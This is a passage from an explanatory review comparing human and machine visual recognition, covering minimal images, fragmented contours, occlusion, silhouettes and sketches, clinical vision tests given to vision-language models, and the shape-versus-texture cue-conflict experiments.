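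Ullman and colleagues found that recognition usually fell sharply when a minimal image was reduced one step further. The share of people who could name the object dropped by an average of 57 percentage points between each minimal image and its hardest reduced version. The researchers then tested five computer models on minimal images and their unrecognisable versions: HMAX, which imitates the visual pathway of primates, a deep CNN, and three older computer vision methods. On these pairs, the average drop was 71 points for people but only 14 for the models, which were also worse than people at recognising the minimal images.

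A full picture of an eagle contains a beak, wings, feathers and an outline, so removing one of them makes little difference to recognition. A minimal image lacks this redundancy, so if a tiny reduction makes it unrecognisable, the reduction must have destroyed something that people were relying on. A model that relied on the same thing should fail at the same step, but the models did not. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision uses features and processes that are critical for recognition and that the models of the time lacked.

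Researchers suspected that the missing process runs from the top down. On this view, a first pass suggests a few candidate objects, and the brain then checks the image against what it has stored about each one. *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017) offers some support, since people who could recognise a minimal image could also consistently point out parts inside it. In a patch showing part of a torso, they could find the tie, the shirt and the jacket.

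Different people also tended to fail on the same patches. In the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Less than Meets the Eye*, Ullman took this as a hint that object recognition "is hardwired and works the same in all of us". The data don't establish that it is hardwired, because the participants had probably all seen many bicycles, eyes and suits, and similar experience could also have taught them to rely on similar features.

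The 57-point figure also needs care, because taking the largest of five drops pushes the average up. But Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021), in *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, confirmed the drop by showing ten of the minimal images and their reduced versions to 20 new people. Viewers who had not seen the object before recognised 80% of the minimal images and 24% of the reduced versions. All ten pairs had dropped by at least 50 points in the original experiment, so this result doesn't show how large the drop typically is.

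### Networks have minimal images of their own

The 2016 comparison was flawed because it tested models on patches that a search had found to be at the edge of what people can recognise. There was no reason to expect a model's limit to be in the same place. A fair test would also search for the patches at which each model fails.

In *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019) had three CNNs classify every possible square region of a given size in 500 ImageNet photographs. They looked for places where shifting the square by one pixel, or shrinking it by two pixels, changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. With squares a fifth as wide as the photograph's shorter side, at least one two-pixel reduction changed ResNet's result for nearly 8% of regions. About one region in 250 met a stricter definition, closer to the one used for humans, in which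 every such reduction changed the result.

These changes affected people less than the networks. Srivastava and colleagues showed 40 of the pairs to separate groups of 20 people, whose accuracy differed by 14.5 percentage points between the two versions. The networks' confidence in the right answer differed by 56 points. For six of the pictures from 2016, a network's fragile regions overlapped with the human minimal images by less than 6%. The human minimal images tended to centre on meaningful parts, such as the eagle's head or wing, while many of the network's fragile regions were mostly background.

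Fonaryov and Lindenbaum (2020), in *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch*, also found sharp drops when they defined minimal images by what a network could recognise. Funke, Borowski and colleagues followed the original procedure most closely in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), repeating the step-by-step search with a network in place of the human participants. The network, BagNet-33, is a CNN that can only use evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels. On the 2016 pictures, its probability for the right category fell by an average of 0.99 between its own minimal images and the best-recognised of their reduced versions. For a pair of glasses, it fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002.

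The sharp drop is therefore not evidence of something special about human vision. Funke and colleagues point out that people show only a small drop on patches where a network's recognition collapses. By the same reasoning, this would mean that people lack features critical for recognition, which nobody would conclude.

The network's drop of 0.99 is not directly comparable with the human drop of 0.71. The human figure is a difference between shares of people, so it can be large only if many people fail at the same point. The network's figure is a change in one network's confidence, and networks often assign probabilities very close to 0 or 1. It does not show that different networks would fail on the same patch. The findings that people agree with one another, and that people and networks fail in different places, still hold, but the later tests undermine the inference that networks lack an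 ability people have.

### Time and eye movements

Participants in the 2016 experiment could look for as long as they liked, while a CNN processes a patch once. Viewing time matters much more for minimal images than for ordinary pictures. Benoni, Harari and Ullman (2020), in *What Takes the Brain so Long*, showed ten minimal images to 332 students for different lengths of time. In half of the timed conditions, a scrambled version of the image followed as a mask. The table gives the percentage recognised.

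| Viewing time | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | 18 | 45 |
| 500 milliseconds | 45 | 48 |
| 1 second | 50 | 59 |
| 2 seconds | 60 | 59 |
| Unlimited | – | 69 |

Another group saw the full pictures and recognised 73% of them, even though each was shown for only 50 milliseconds and then masked. People were also slow to recognise patches slightly larger than the minimal ones, naming 93% of them with unlimited time but only 34% when they were shown for 200 milliseconds and then masked.

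People would also have done badly on minimal images with the standard masked exposure of 200 milliseconds. Benoni and colleagues asked people to name the object freely rather than choose from sixteen categories, so their rates are not directly comparable with those from the standard experiment. Even so, much of the human success in 2016 must have depended on processing that the standard experiment is designed to cut short.

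Benoni and colleagues thought eye movements were unlikely to explain why recognition takes so long, because the patches were small enough to fit in central vision. They also doubted that people were slowly gathering evidence, as they do when judging which way a cloud of flickering dots is drifting, since a still image provides all its evidence at once. They favoured the top-down explanation, in which the brain repeatedly compares the parts of the image with a stored model of the object.

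A year later, Gruber and colleagues found evidence that eye movements do matter. In two small pilot sessions, they stopped people from scanning the minimal images. Five participants had to keep their eyes on a cross in the centre. For another five, the display moved with the eye so that the image stayed in the same place on the retina. Recognition was about 30% in both groups, compared with 80% for people who could look around freely for the same three seconds.

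These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Benoni's participants were also told to look at a central mark, yet they recognised about 60% of the same ten objects after two seconds. Benoni and colleagues describe no eye tracking, so their participants may have looked around anyway. The size of the effect is also uncertain because each of Gruber's pilot groups had only five people.

Gruber and colleagues then simulated how cells in the retina would respond as each person's eyes moved over the image. A simple classifier could tell recognised from unrecognised trials 81% of the time using the simulated responses from the fourth pause between large eye movements, about two and a half seconds in. Eye speed alone did not predict recognition, and neither did simulations that combined one trial's movements with another trial's image. But the classifier did no better than chance on the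 second, third and fifth pauses, and there is no clear explanation for why the fourth differed.

These experiments suggest that people use a process on minimal images that single-pass CNNs lack, whether that is top-down checking, eye movements or both. This supports half of the 2016 conclusion, but the experiments provide much less evidence about whether people also use different features. A network may not need the same process to get the same result, however. Funke and colleagues note that any feedback process that runs for a limited time can be unrolled into a longer single pass, with each round of feedback becoming another set of layers.

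### Joining up broken contours

A minimal image shows a single piece of an object. Another way to remove information is to break the object's whole outline into separate strokes. People can often still recognise a saucepan drawn this way, because they link strokes that line up into a continuous edge. Vision scientists call this contour integration. It is easier when the strokes point along the edge, and some cells in the visual cortex of primates respond strongly to aligned strokes.

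Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, tested 50 people and 1,038 networks on fragmented pictures of objects. They started with existing colour pictures of objects without backgrounds, four from each of twelve categories such as banana, boot, sewing machine and shovel. A filter found the edges in each picture, and a program placed small elements along them. The elements were either short line segments that followed the direction of the edge, or round spots of light called phosphenes, which have no direction. Each picture came in nine versions, with between 12% and 100% of the maximum number of elements.

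Half of the participants saw segments and half saw phosphenes. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Participants started with the sparsest versions, worked up to the densest, and then saw complete contours and the original colour pictures. This order could have let them learn the objects, so the researchers tested ten new people on only the densest fragments, the complete contours and the colour pictures, and found the same accuracy.

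The researchers tested the networks in two ways. In the zero-shot test, 621 networks gave their usual ImageNet answers, which the researchers mapped to the twelve categories. In the other test, they kept each network's internal features but fitted a new final stage to 120 fragmented pictures, ten for each category, at the same density as the test pictures. Unlike the people, these networks therefore had some practice with fragments.

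Human accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of elements. If $x$ is the percentage of elements present, the best fit was:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.29 \ln x - 0.51$$

According to the fits, doubling the number of elements therefore raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for people, 6 for networks with a new final stage and 3 for zero-shot networks. The table shows the accuracy that each fit implies, in per cent. Guessing would score 8.3%.

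| Elements present | People | Networks with new final stage | Zero-shot networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21 | 25 | 7 |
| 35% | 52 | 35 | 11 |
| 100% | 83 | 44 | 15 |

People and most networks recognised the colour pictures and complete contours almost perfectly, so the typical network had difficulty only when the contours were fragmented. Networks given a new final stage matched people on the sparsest pictures but improved far less with each added element.

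Scores varied widely around these averages. Across all conditions, including the complete pictures, the average person scored 59% and the best network with a new final stage scored 55%. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without any practice. The amount of training data best predicted a network's score, with a correlation of 0.81, and the strongest networks had trained on up to five billion images. Design mattered little. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, CNNs averaged 32.5% and vision transformers 31.2%.

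People did much better with segments than with phosphenes, and the advantage was about the same at every density. On average, the networks showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Lonnqvist and colleagues call the difference between the two scores integration bias. This bias was larger in networks trained on more images, and networks with a larger bias were more accurate on fragments and on other degraded images. The researchers conclude that contour integration underlies human-like recognition and that a network can learn it from enough data, without a specialised architecture.

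*Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract about the same experiment, is much more cautious. It describes all the networks as far below human level on fragments, without mentioning GPT-4o. It also reports that contour integration in networks seems independent of their general ability to recognise objects. Since people and networks both recognise colour pictures easily, Herzog and colleagues ask whether recognising contours and recognising objects might be separate processes, even in people.

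The data seem to support the cautious reading better. A network that scores near chance on both kinds of element cannot have a large difference between its two scores, so the measure itself produces some correlation between integration bias and accuracy. More training data could also raise both without one causing the other.

The advantage for segments may not reflect contour integration either. A segment shows the direction of the edge at one spot, which a phosphene does not, and a network could use that local information without linking segments together. Funke and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a task that seemed to require integration. They retrained a ResNet-50 to tell closed contours from open ones, and it got 99.95% right, compared with 88% for people. But its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in colour or width. BagNet-33 reached nearly 90% even though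 it can only use small patches, apparently by detecting the loose end of a short line. ResNet-50 did not seem to rely on that cue, but a network could clearly solve the task without following the contour.

Training on fragments gives more direct evidence. Lonnqvist and colleagues trained a small CNN, ResNet-18, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and fragmented versions of them. It became better at recognising fragments and acquired an integration bias, though its accuracy on colour pictures fell slightly. It also relied more on shape when shape and texture conflicted. Training on complete contours had little or no such effect, so the benefit did not come simply from seeing line drawings.

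### Objects behind occluders

In everyday life, objects are often occluded, meaning that something covers part of them. When little is hidden, people recognise objects almost as well as when they are fully visible. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), 165 people were 93% accurate on intact pictures and 87% accurate in one of the occluded conditions, where they also took about 30 milliseconds longer to respond.

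In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) used much heavier occlusion, covering ImageNet photographs with randomly placed circles that left between 7% and 100% of the picture visible. Twenty-seven people and 24 networks sorted the pictures into sixteen everyday categories. The people saw each picture in a masked exposure of 200 milliseconds.

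People and networks both did well on uncovered photographs. When parts of the photographs were covered, image-only networks with smaller training sets became much less accurate, while several vision-language models did better than people, even on heavily covered pictures. Tousi and colleagues suggest that learning from language helps a network infer the hidden parts.

The vision-language models' advantage may, however, come partly or wholly from the amount of training data. They had trained on very large collections, and one image-only network trained on more than 100 million images also beat people. The vision-language models had also been fine-tuned to give ImageNet categories, so any help from language must have come from what they learned earlier, not from text available during the test.

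Some of the machines' success may come from the background, as with the sticker-covered pictures of *LAION-C*. The circles were spread across the whole photograph, not just the object, so bits of road or sky often remained visible. Tousi and colleagues point out that networks trained on large collections may readily use this context, while people had little time to do so.

These results, along with GPT-4o's on broken contours, support a much narrower conclusion than the one drawn in 2016. Ullman and colleagues were right that the models of their time handled fragments badly, but this was not a permanent limit of systems that learn from labelled or captioned images. Networks can now recognise many fragmented objects as well as people can after a glimpse, mainly because they are trained on more data. These results do not settle whether networks can match people on minimal images. A photograph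 partly hidden by circles still shows sharp pieces from all over the scene, whereas a minimal image is a single coarse patch that takes people seconds to make sense of.

The difference in error patterns has outlasted the difference in accuracy. Tousi and colleagues compared which categories people and networks found hard, and no network agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. The gap was wider for the specific wrong answers given, where the two best vision-language models reached about half the agreement found between people. These models tended to make understandable mistakes, such as taking a dog for a bear or a truck for a car. Many image-only networks instead answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the picture showed, probably because the circles covering it looked like parts of those objects.

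## Recognising silhouettes, line drawings and sketches

Someone who sketches a bicycle leaves out most of the information a photograph would contain, as a strong blur does, but chooses what to keep. They will usually draw the wheels and frame and leave out the colour, the shading and the street behind. Abstraction here means this selective simplification. In *The Bull*, a series of eleven prints from 1945, Pablo Picasso made each bull sparser than the one before, and most people can still tell roughly what the sparsest ones show.

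A network's failure on a sketch therefore means something different from a failure on a strongly blurred photograph, where the evidence it needed may be gone. The lines of a sketch are sharp and dark, so the network receives all of them. If people can name the sketch and the network cannot, the network probably depends on features that the person drawing thought unnecessary. The comparison slightly favours people, because people draw for other people and share conventions with them.

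Silhouettes and computer-traced outlines fall between the two. They remove surface texture and keep the object's exact edge, without anyone judging which parts matter. A teapot's silhouette shows the spout and handle from the side, but may be a lumpy disc from above.

### Sketches drawn against the clock

Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues (2023) collected sketches at several levels of abstraction for *SEVA* by limiting how long people could draw. They recruited 5,563 people online and asked each to draw 16 objects from a list of 128, including lion, banjo and car. Each person saw a colour photograph with the object's name and had at most 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per drawing. They told participants to make the kind of object recognisable, use the photograph only as a reminder, and add no background or writing. About 90% of participants drew with a mouse or trackpad. The study produced 89,797 usable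 sketches, and people with less time drew fewer strokes.

In another 1,709 sessions, participants, including some who had drawn sketches themselves, named 8,192 of the sketches. They typed a guess, chose a matching entry from a list of 1,854 object names, and could add up to four more guesses if unsure. For each object and time limit, Mukherjee and colleagues then pooled the answers for all 16 sketches, such as every lion drawn in four seconds, and calculated three scores.

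Accuracy is the share of the pooled answers that were right. Entropy measures how widely the answers spread. If a share $p_i$ of the answers went to label $i$, it is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same label and rises as answers spread over more labels. The third score, semantic neighbour preference, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the labels people choose most often are close in meaning to the right one. It would be about 0.5 if people chose all labels equally often.

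| Drawing time | Human accuracy | Entropy | Semantic neighbour preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 1.958 | 0.628 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 1.814 | 0.701 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 1.690 | 0.750 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 1.555 | 0.787 |

A random choice from 1,854 names would be right about once in two thousand tries, so these accuracies are above chance even though they look very low. The extra guesses also seem to count as answers, which would lower the score. Even the four-second sketches led people towards related labels, so a sketch can convey the general kind of object without identifying it exactly.

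Mukherjee and colleagues compared these results with 17 networks, most of them trained on ImageNet. For each network, they trained a simple classifier to name sketches from the network's internal features, then tested it on sketches it had not seen. This gave the networks practice with sketches and in effect limited them to 128 names, so their raw accuracy can't be compared with people's, but the patterns across sketches are still informative.

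With more detailed sketches, people and networks both became more accurate, their answers varied less, and their mistakes were closer in meaning to the right label. Going by the fitted slopes, each doubling of the drawing time raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points for people and nearly 10 for the networks, while the entropy of their answers fell by about 0.14 for people and only 0.03 for the networks. The entropy figures are not quite on the same scale, since a network gave one answer per sketch and people gave a dozen or more.

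Mukherjee and colleagues also found that people and networks had difficulty with the same kinds of sketch, to some degree. Networks that better predicted human accuracy also tended to be uncertain where people were. CLIP was among the most accurate networks and the closest to people. But on all three measures, even the closest networks agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

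Because the answers are pooled across drawings, the entropy result is limited evidence about ambiguity. Answers to the 16 lion drawings could vary because each drawing looks like several things, or because each clearly looks like one thing, but that thing differs between drawings. Only the first would show that the same few lines can suggest several things to people and networks.

### Sketches drawn by a machine

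A drawing program also has to select what to keep, so its sketches are another way to see which features it prioritises. Mukherjee and colleagues used CLIPasso, a program that places a fixed number of curves on a blank page and adjusts them until CLIP represents the drawing and a photograph similarly. It drew the same 2,048 photographs that people had drawn, using 4, 8, 16 or 32 strokes. People then named the sketches using the same procedure as before.

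CLIPasso's sketches were about as recognisable as human sketches at the matching level of detail. Viewers gave its most detailed sketches a similar mix of labels to the human ones, including wrong labels. They gave its sparsest sketches a different mix from the human sketches made in four seconds. With many strokes, a person and CLIPasso can both cover most of the object, but with only a few they have to select the most important features, and they seem to select differently.

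This suggests that CLIP's essential features differ from ours, but the evidence has two weaknesses. Even the same artist might draw different things when limited to four strokes than when limited to four seconds. And when a drawing is barely recognisable, guesses vary so much that two groups of people would produce somewhat different lists of labels for it.

### Shapes hidden in scenery

Vision-language models that answer in words can name a shape without an extra classifier. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Hemmat, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested 14 of these models on IllusionBench, a collection of about 32,500 generated pictures. They gave an image generator a black-and-white shape and the name of a scene, such as "ocean" or "medieval village", and it arranged the scenery to form the shape. From a slight distance, the roofs and streets of a village might look like an animal. One set of pictures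 used 16 kinds of object, another used 21 brand logos, and a third used icons from six broad classes.

The models were told that the scenery formed a shape, given the possible shapes and scenes in one list, and asked to name the shape in one word. Most models identified it in only 10% to 30% of the pictures. GPT-4o was the best at this. Nearly all the models were better at naming the scene when asked for that instead.

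Human annotators were right about 95.6% of the objects, 97.2% of the logos and 96.8% of the icons. Hemmat and colleagues say these figures only confirm that the shapes are visible and are not meant for direct comparison with the models. The annotators had seen worked examples and completed a ten-image practice test. Still, practice would need to have a very large effect to explain a gap of this size.

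Before building the pictures, Hemmat and colleagues tested the models on plain black-and-white silhouettes and kept only those the models could name. The models could therefore recognise the shapes, but they could not pick them out when a detailed scene competed with them. In this respect, the pictures resemble cue-conflict images more than sketches, since they add misleading information instead of removing detail.

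Worked examples barely helped the models. One open model, LLaVA, scored 97.9% after seeing a single example of the right shape in a different scene, but only because it repeated the example's label.

Retraining helped much more. Hemmat and colleagues trained CLIP on pictures from five kinds of scene and tested it on pictures from six other kinds, made with different source shapes. Training only a new final layer gave 22.4% accuracy, while the best method of retraining the whole network gave 73.0%. CLIP's architecture could therefore learn to find these shapes, but its ordinary training had not made them easy to read from its features.

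### Photographs reduced to silhouettes

In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 vision-language models on photographs and silhouettes of the same objects. They made the silhouettes from existing images that already had each object's exact area marked. They turned that area white and everything else black, then shrank the result to at most 200 pixels across. Seven of the models were proprietary, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other 19 were open models with 1 to 26 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading systems.

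The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for 16 of the open models.

| What the images show | Categories | Photograph | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday things, such as buses and trains | 20 | 64.2 | 44.9 |
| Objects with intricate edges | 125 | 39.8 | 26.3 |
| Thin objects, such as combs and mops | 193 | 47.5 | 46.5 |
| Animals and objects from ImageNet | 100 | 41.4 | 6.2 |
| Bird species | 200 | 10.5 | 0.7 |
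| Pokémon, the creatures of a Japanese game series | 1,160 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Baranwal and colleagues call the drop in performance from photographs to silhouettes the "Texture Bias Cliff" and conclude that the models do not understand geometric structure. Because the larger open models did no better than the smaller ones, they also conclude that the failure comes from the models' design.

Their own results for the proprietary models make that hard to accept. On Pokémon silhouettes, where no open model exceeded 3.1%, GPT-4.1 scored 49.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.1%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct on 27.6% of the colour pictures and 27.4% of the silhouettes, so it hardly lost anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the other hand, fell from 78.2% to 23.0%. Performance on silhouettes evidently varies a great deal among systems that all read images and write text. (The Claude Sonnet 4.5 figure needs some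 caution, because a separate breakdown gives it only 33.6% on the oldest Pokémon and 18.4% on the newest.)

The only human baseline is for Pokémon. Baranwal and colleagues report, without giving a source, that dedicated fans can name about 70% of the creatures from the first generation of games but almost none from later generations. GPT-4.1 scored 58.2% on the first generation, so fans would beat it there, but that generation makes up only a fifth of the test. If fans score below 10% on the rest, their overall accuracy would be about 20% at most, less than half of GPT-4.1's.

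The models probably fell back on names that were common in their training text when they could make out little from a silhouette. First-generation creatures made up 79.2% of the open models' wrong answers on Pokémon silhouettes, and across the ImageNet silhouettes the models answered "afghan hound" more than 17,800 times. Familiarity matters for people too, since Pokémon fans do best on the creatures they know best.

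### The tests used with patients

Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) got very different results in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*. Between August and November 2024, they gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 51 tests, with 1,586 trials in total, of the kind neuropsychologists use to find out which part of a patient's vision is impaired. Twenty-nine of the tests came from clinical batteries and 22 from a toolbox based on classic psychology experiments. The human scores came from published norms for 24 tests and from 60 people recruited online for the rest.

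The models named outlines and silhouettes of familiar objects at least as well as people did. The images were white shapes on a black background and covered 36 categories, excluding a few faulty silhouettes. The models could give free-form answers. They could also match pictures of the same object from different angles.

The three models also had trouble with tasks that look much simpler, such as judging whether two lines were the same length, two circles were the same size, or the gaps in two rings were in the same position. They could name separate letters and shapes but did considerably worse when these overlapped. All three scored below chance at matching partly hidden shapes.

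Clinicians count a score as a significant deficit when it is more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. By that standard, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had deficits on 18 of the 50 tests that allowed the calculation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had deficits on 16. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, Storrs says that a person with these results would probably be diagnosed with visual form agnosia, a difficulty in interpreting shapes that can follow brain damage. Such patients usually also have trouble recognising objects. Only a few case reports describe people who recognise real objects but cannot identify simple shapes or separate overlapping ones.

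Tangtartharakul and Storrs suggest that the training data explain the pattern. Web captions often name the object in a picture but seldom describe the length of a line or the position of the gap in a ring. A model trained on them could learn which outlines go with the word "banana" without learning to compare shapes in general. If that is what happens, naming silhouettes is weaker evidence of human-like shape perception than it might seem.

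Another possible explanation is that the models handle some task formats better than others. In most of the recognition tests, the models had to give a name, while in most of the simpler tests they had to compare images and choose between options. The overlapping-letter test controls for this, because the models had to name the letters in both versions and still did worse when the letters overlapped. Some other results rest on very few trials, and one of the clinical batteries has only five per test.

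### Why the silhouette results disagree

Baranwal and colleagues found that vision-language models fail to recognise silhouettes, while Tangtartharakul and Storrs found that models name them easily. Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests, which are summarised here along with a newer one, *More Accurate, Less Human*.

| Test | Pictures | Categories | How the model answers | What counts as right |
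|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hemmat and colleagues | Scenery that forms a shape | 6 to 21 | One word from a list of shapes and scenes | The shape's name |
| Baranwal and colleagues | Silhouettes cut from photographs | 20 to 1,160 | Freely | The exact label |
| Tangtartharakul and Storrs | Clean silhouettes and line drawings | 36 | Freely | The everyday name or a narrower one |
| *More Accurate, Less Human* | Silhouettes from an earlier laboratory study | 16 | One name from a list | The listed name |

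Baranwal and colleagues gave no credit for synonyms, so a model that answered "boot" for an image labelled "boots" would score nothing. This probably helps explain why the open models scored only 64.2% on ordinary colour photographs of 20 everyday things. The rule can also exaggerate the effect of removing texture. A model may recognise the breed in a photograph of a Walker hound but sensibly answer "dog" for the silhouette, which would be marked correct in the Auckland study but wrong in BareBones.

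Even when the scoring stays the same, accuracy on silhouettes depends on whether the outline is enough to tell the categories apart. Fine categories can make this very hard. The 16 open models scored 44.9% on silhouettes of everyday things but only 0.7% on those of bird species. Most people would fail on the birds too, because a blue jay's silhouette lacks the blue and many birds have much the same outline. Yet even with 193 kinds of thin object to choose from, the models lost only one point, because a comb or a mop is nearly all outline to begin with.

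The images also come from different sources. Some of the BareBones photographs show objects in unusual poses or partly hidden, and a silhouette of half a bus may look like a car. The Auckland tests used higher-resolution silhouettes of whole, isolated objects. Baranwal and colleagues acknowledge that their 200-pixel limit may have caused some of the errors.

The models' capability explains more of the disagreement than their age. The BareBones averages for each image set come from small open models, whereas Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested only leading commercial ones. Age does not explain the disagreement, since the proprietary models in BareBones were mostly newer than those Tangtartharakul and Storrs tested.

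BareBones still shows that the open models depended to a fair degree on colour, texture or background, since they lost about 19 points on everyday things under the same scoring rule. Without human scores on the same silhouettes, we can't tell whether the models depended on these cues more than people do.

### What the newest models can do

The best recent evidence on everyday silhouettes comes from *More Accurate, Less Human*, which compared 45 models with ten people on 80 silhouettes. The models ranged from older image encoders to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Thirty-four of them were more accurate than the people, who saw each silhouette only briefly. People were still more accurate than models on silhouettes in the 2021 benchmark, so that gap has closed.

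The errors have converged much less. Only four of those 34 models, all proprietary, made errors as consistent with people's as people's were with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent. The other 30 fell below this human level, with a median of 78% of it, though several were as accurate as the leading four. SigLIP, a dual encoder, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors, whereas CLIP was only about as accurate as people but came close to the human level of consistency.

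With only 80 images, each of these consistency scores has a wide margin of error, and the top four of 45 such scores will include some raised by chance. It is plausible that a few leading models now have trouble with the same silhouettes as people do, but a larger test would have to confirm it.

Recent evidence on sketches is much scarcer. *O3SLM* (2025) reports that open vision-language models struggled to understand hand-drawn sketches, and addresses this by training a model on many computer-generated sketches paired with photographs and text. It does not show how well the leading proprietary models would do on drawings as sparse as the four-second ones. The IllusionBench results are also dated, since every model tested is from 2024 or earlier.

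Much newer models than those tested in Auckland still had difficulty with lines and unfamiliar shapes. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 failed at comparing two images and at following a continuous contour, and on two versions of the tasks they barely beat random guessing. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used 17 tasks that require looking back and forth across an image, such as counting separate regions or listing the crossings along a line in order. GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the items and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. None of the six models tested solved any of the items about line crossings.

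There is also a gap between people and models on visual puzzles, though these require reasoning as well as recognition. In *VRIQ* (2026), Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 53.1% on such puzzles, while people scored 90.3% on a subset with abstract shapes.

Some of these weaknesses may now be shrinking. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks, selected partly for their difficulty. GPT-6 Astra matched people on two-dimensional spatial reasoning (96.0% against their 95.8%) but trailed them on counting (82.7% against 94.0%), telling apart very similar images (86.1% against 96.5%) and the hardest recognition tests (77.0% against 98.9%). Across all the benchmarks, the systems came closest to human or specialist performance when interpreting what a picture shows, and fell furthest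 short on exact measurement or reconstruction.

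## Shape against texture: what the cue-conflict test measures

A network that recognised objects mainly by surface texture would make many more errors on noisy images, blurred images, silhouettes and line drawings than people who relied on shape. By 2018 this difference had become a serious possible explanation for why networks failed on images that people could recognise.

Until then, the usual view was that CNNs build up shapes in stages, from edges to parts such as wheels and then to whole cars. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) listed findings that did not fit this view. CNNs did badly on sketches, which keep shape but lose texture, yet they could still classify pictures with their overall shape scrambled. BagNets, which can only use evidence from small patches, did surprisingly well on ordinary photographs. With patches of 9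 by 9 pixels, which can hold some fur but not a wheel, a BagNet had the right ImageNet category among its top five guesses for 70% of photographs, compared with 93% for ResNet-50. If texture alone is enough to classify most training images, training does little to make a network use shape.

Silhouettes cannot test this idea cleanly. A black shape on a white background is unlike the photographs a network trained on, and the network might fail for that reason alone. Geirhos and colleagues therefore made fairly natural-looking images in which the shape matches one category and the texture matches another.

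### How the images are made

The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of the usual sixteen categories, and 48 texture images, three for each category. For animals, a texture image is typically a close-up of skin or fur. Many manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so their texture images show a crowd of the same object, such as dozens of bottles. They kept only images that all four of their networks classified correctly.

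They then combined an object and a texture by style transfer, a technique that relies on the internal responses of a CNN. Let $F_{ik}$ be the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in the image. These responses record what is where, and they stand for the picture's content. To get its style, the technique multiplies the responses of each pair of filters and adds up the results over all positions:

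$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

The sum records which patterns tend to occur together but not where they occur. A program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its $F$ resembles the object photograph's and its $G$ resembles the texture image's. Given one such image, a cat covered in elephant skin, a standard ResNet-50 labelled it an Indian elephant with a probability of 64%.

These are cue-conflict images. The full set has 1,280, five for each combination of a shape category and a texture category. The analysis excludes the 80 images in which the two categories are the same, because their cues don't conflict.

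### What people and networks answered

Ten people saw the images in the standard masked procedure. The instructions told them to click on the category they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. The table gives the share of shape answers among answers that named either the shape or the texture.

| Observer | Shape answers |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
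| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Another ten people, told to ignore the texture and name the shape, gave almost exactly the same answers, so people seem to go by shape without being told to. A CNN trained on a different collection, Open Images, had a similar preference to the networks trained on ImageNet, so that preference was not specific to ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues also claimed that relying on shape makes recognition robust. They retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the label. The network's share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. It also handled noise, low contrast and most other distortions better than the standard network, though it had not trained on any of them. They saw reliance on shape as a simple explanation for human robustness, because noise, rain and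 snow easily disturb an object's texture but leave its shape fairly stable.

The exception was blurred images, on which the retrained network did worse than the standard one, even though an observer relying on shape should do well on them. Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the paintings contained too much fine detail and had made the network depend on sharp edges. If they were right, the network had learned to rely partly on sharp edges and only partly on the overall form that people can see in a blurred bicycle.

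Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, used a simpler way to make conflicting images. They filled silhouettes with the texture of another object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. They showed 40 of these to VGG-19, which ranked all 1,000 ImageNet categories for each image. Its top answer matched the shape for 5 images and the texture for 4. For the other 31 it matched neither, and the shape's category ranked 209th on average. In pilot tests, people readily named all the shapes.

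The kind of object mattered too. VGG-19 gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for 14 of 20 manufactured objects, but for only 3 of 20 animals. When Geirhos and colleagues used filled silhouettes as a control, their networks were less biased towards texture than they had been with style transfer. The apparent strength of the bias therefore depends a good deal on how the images are made.

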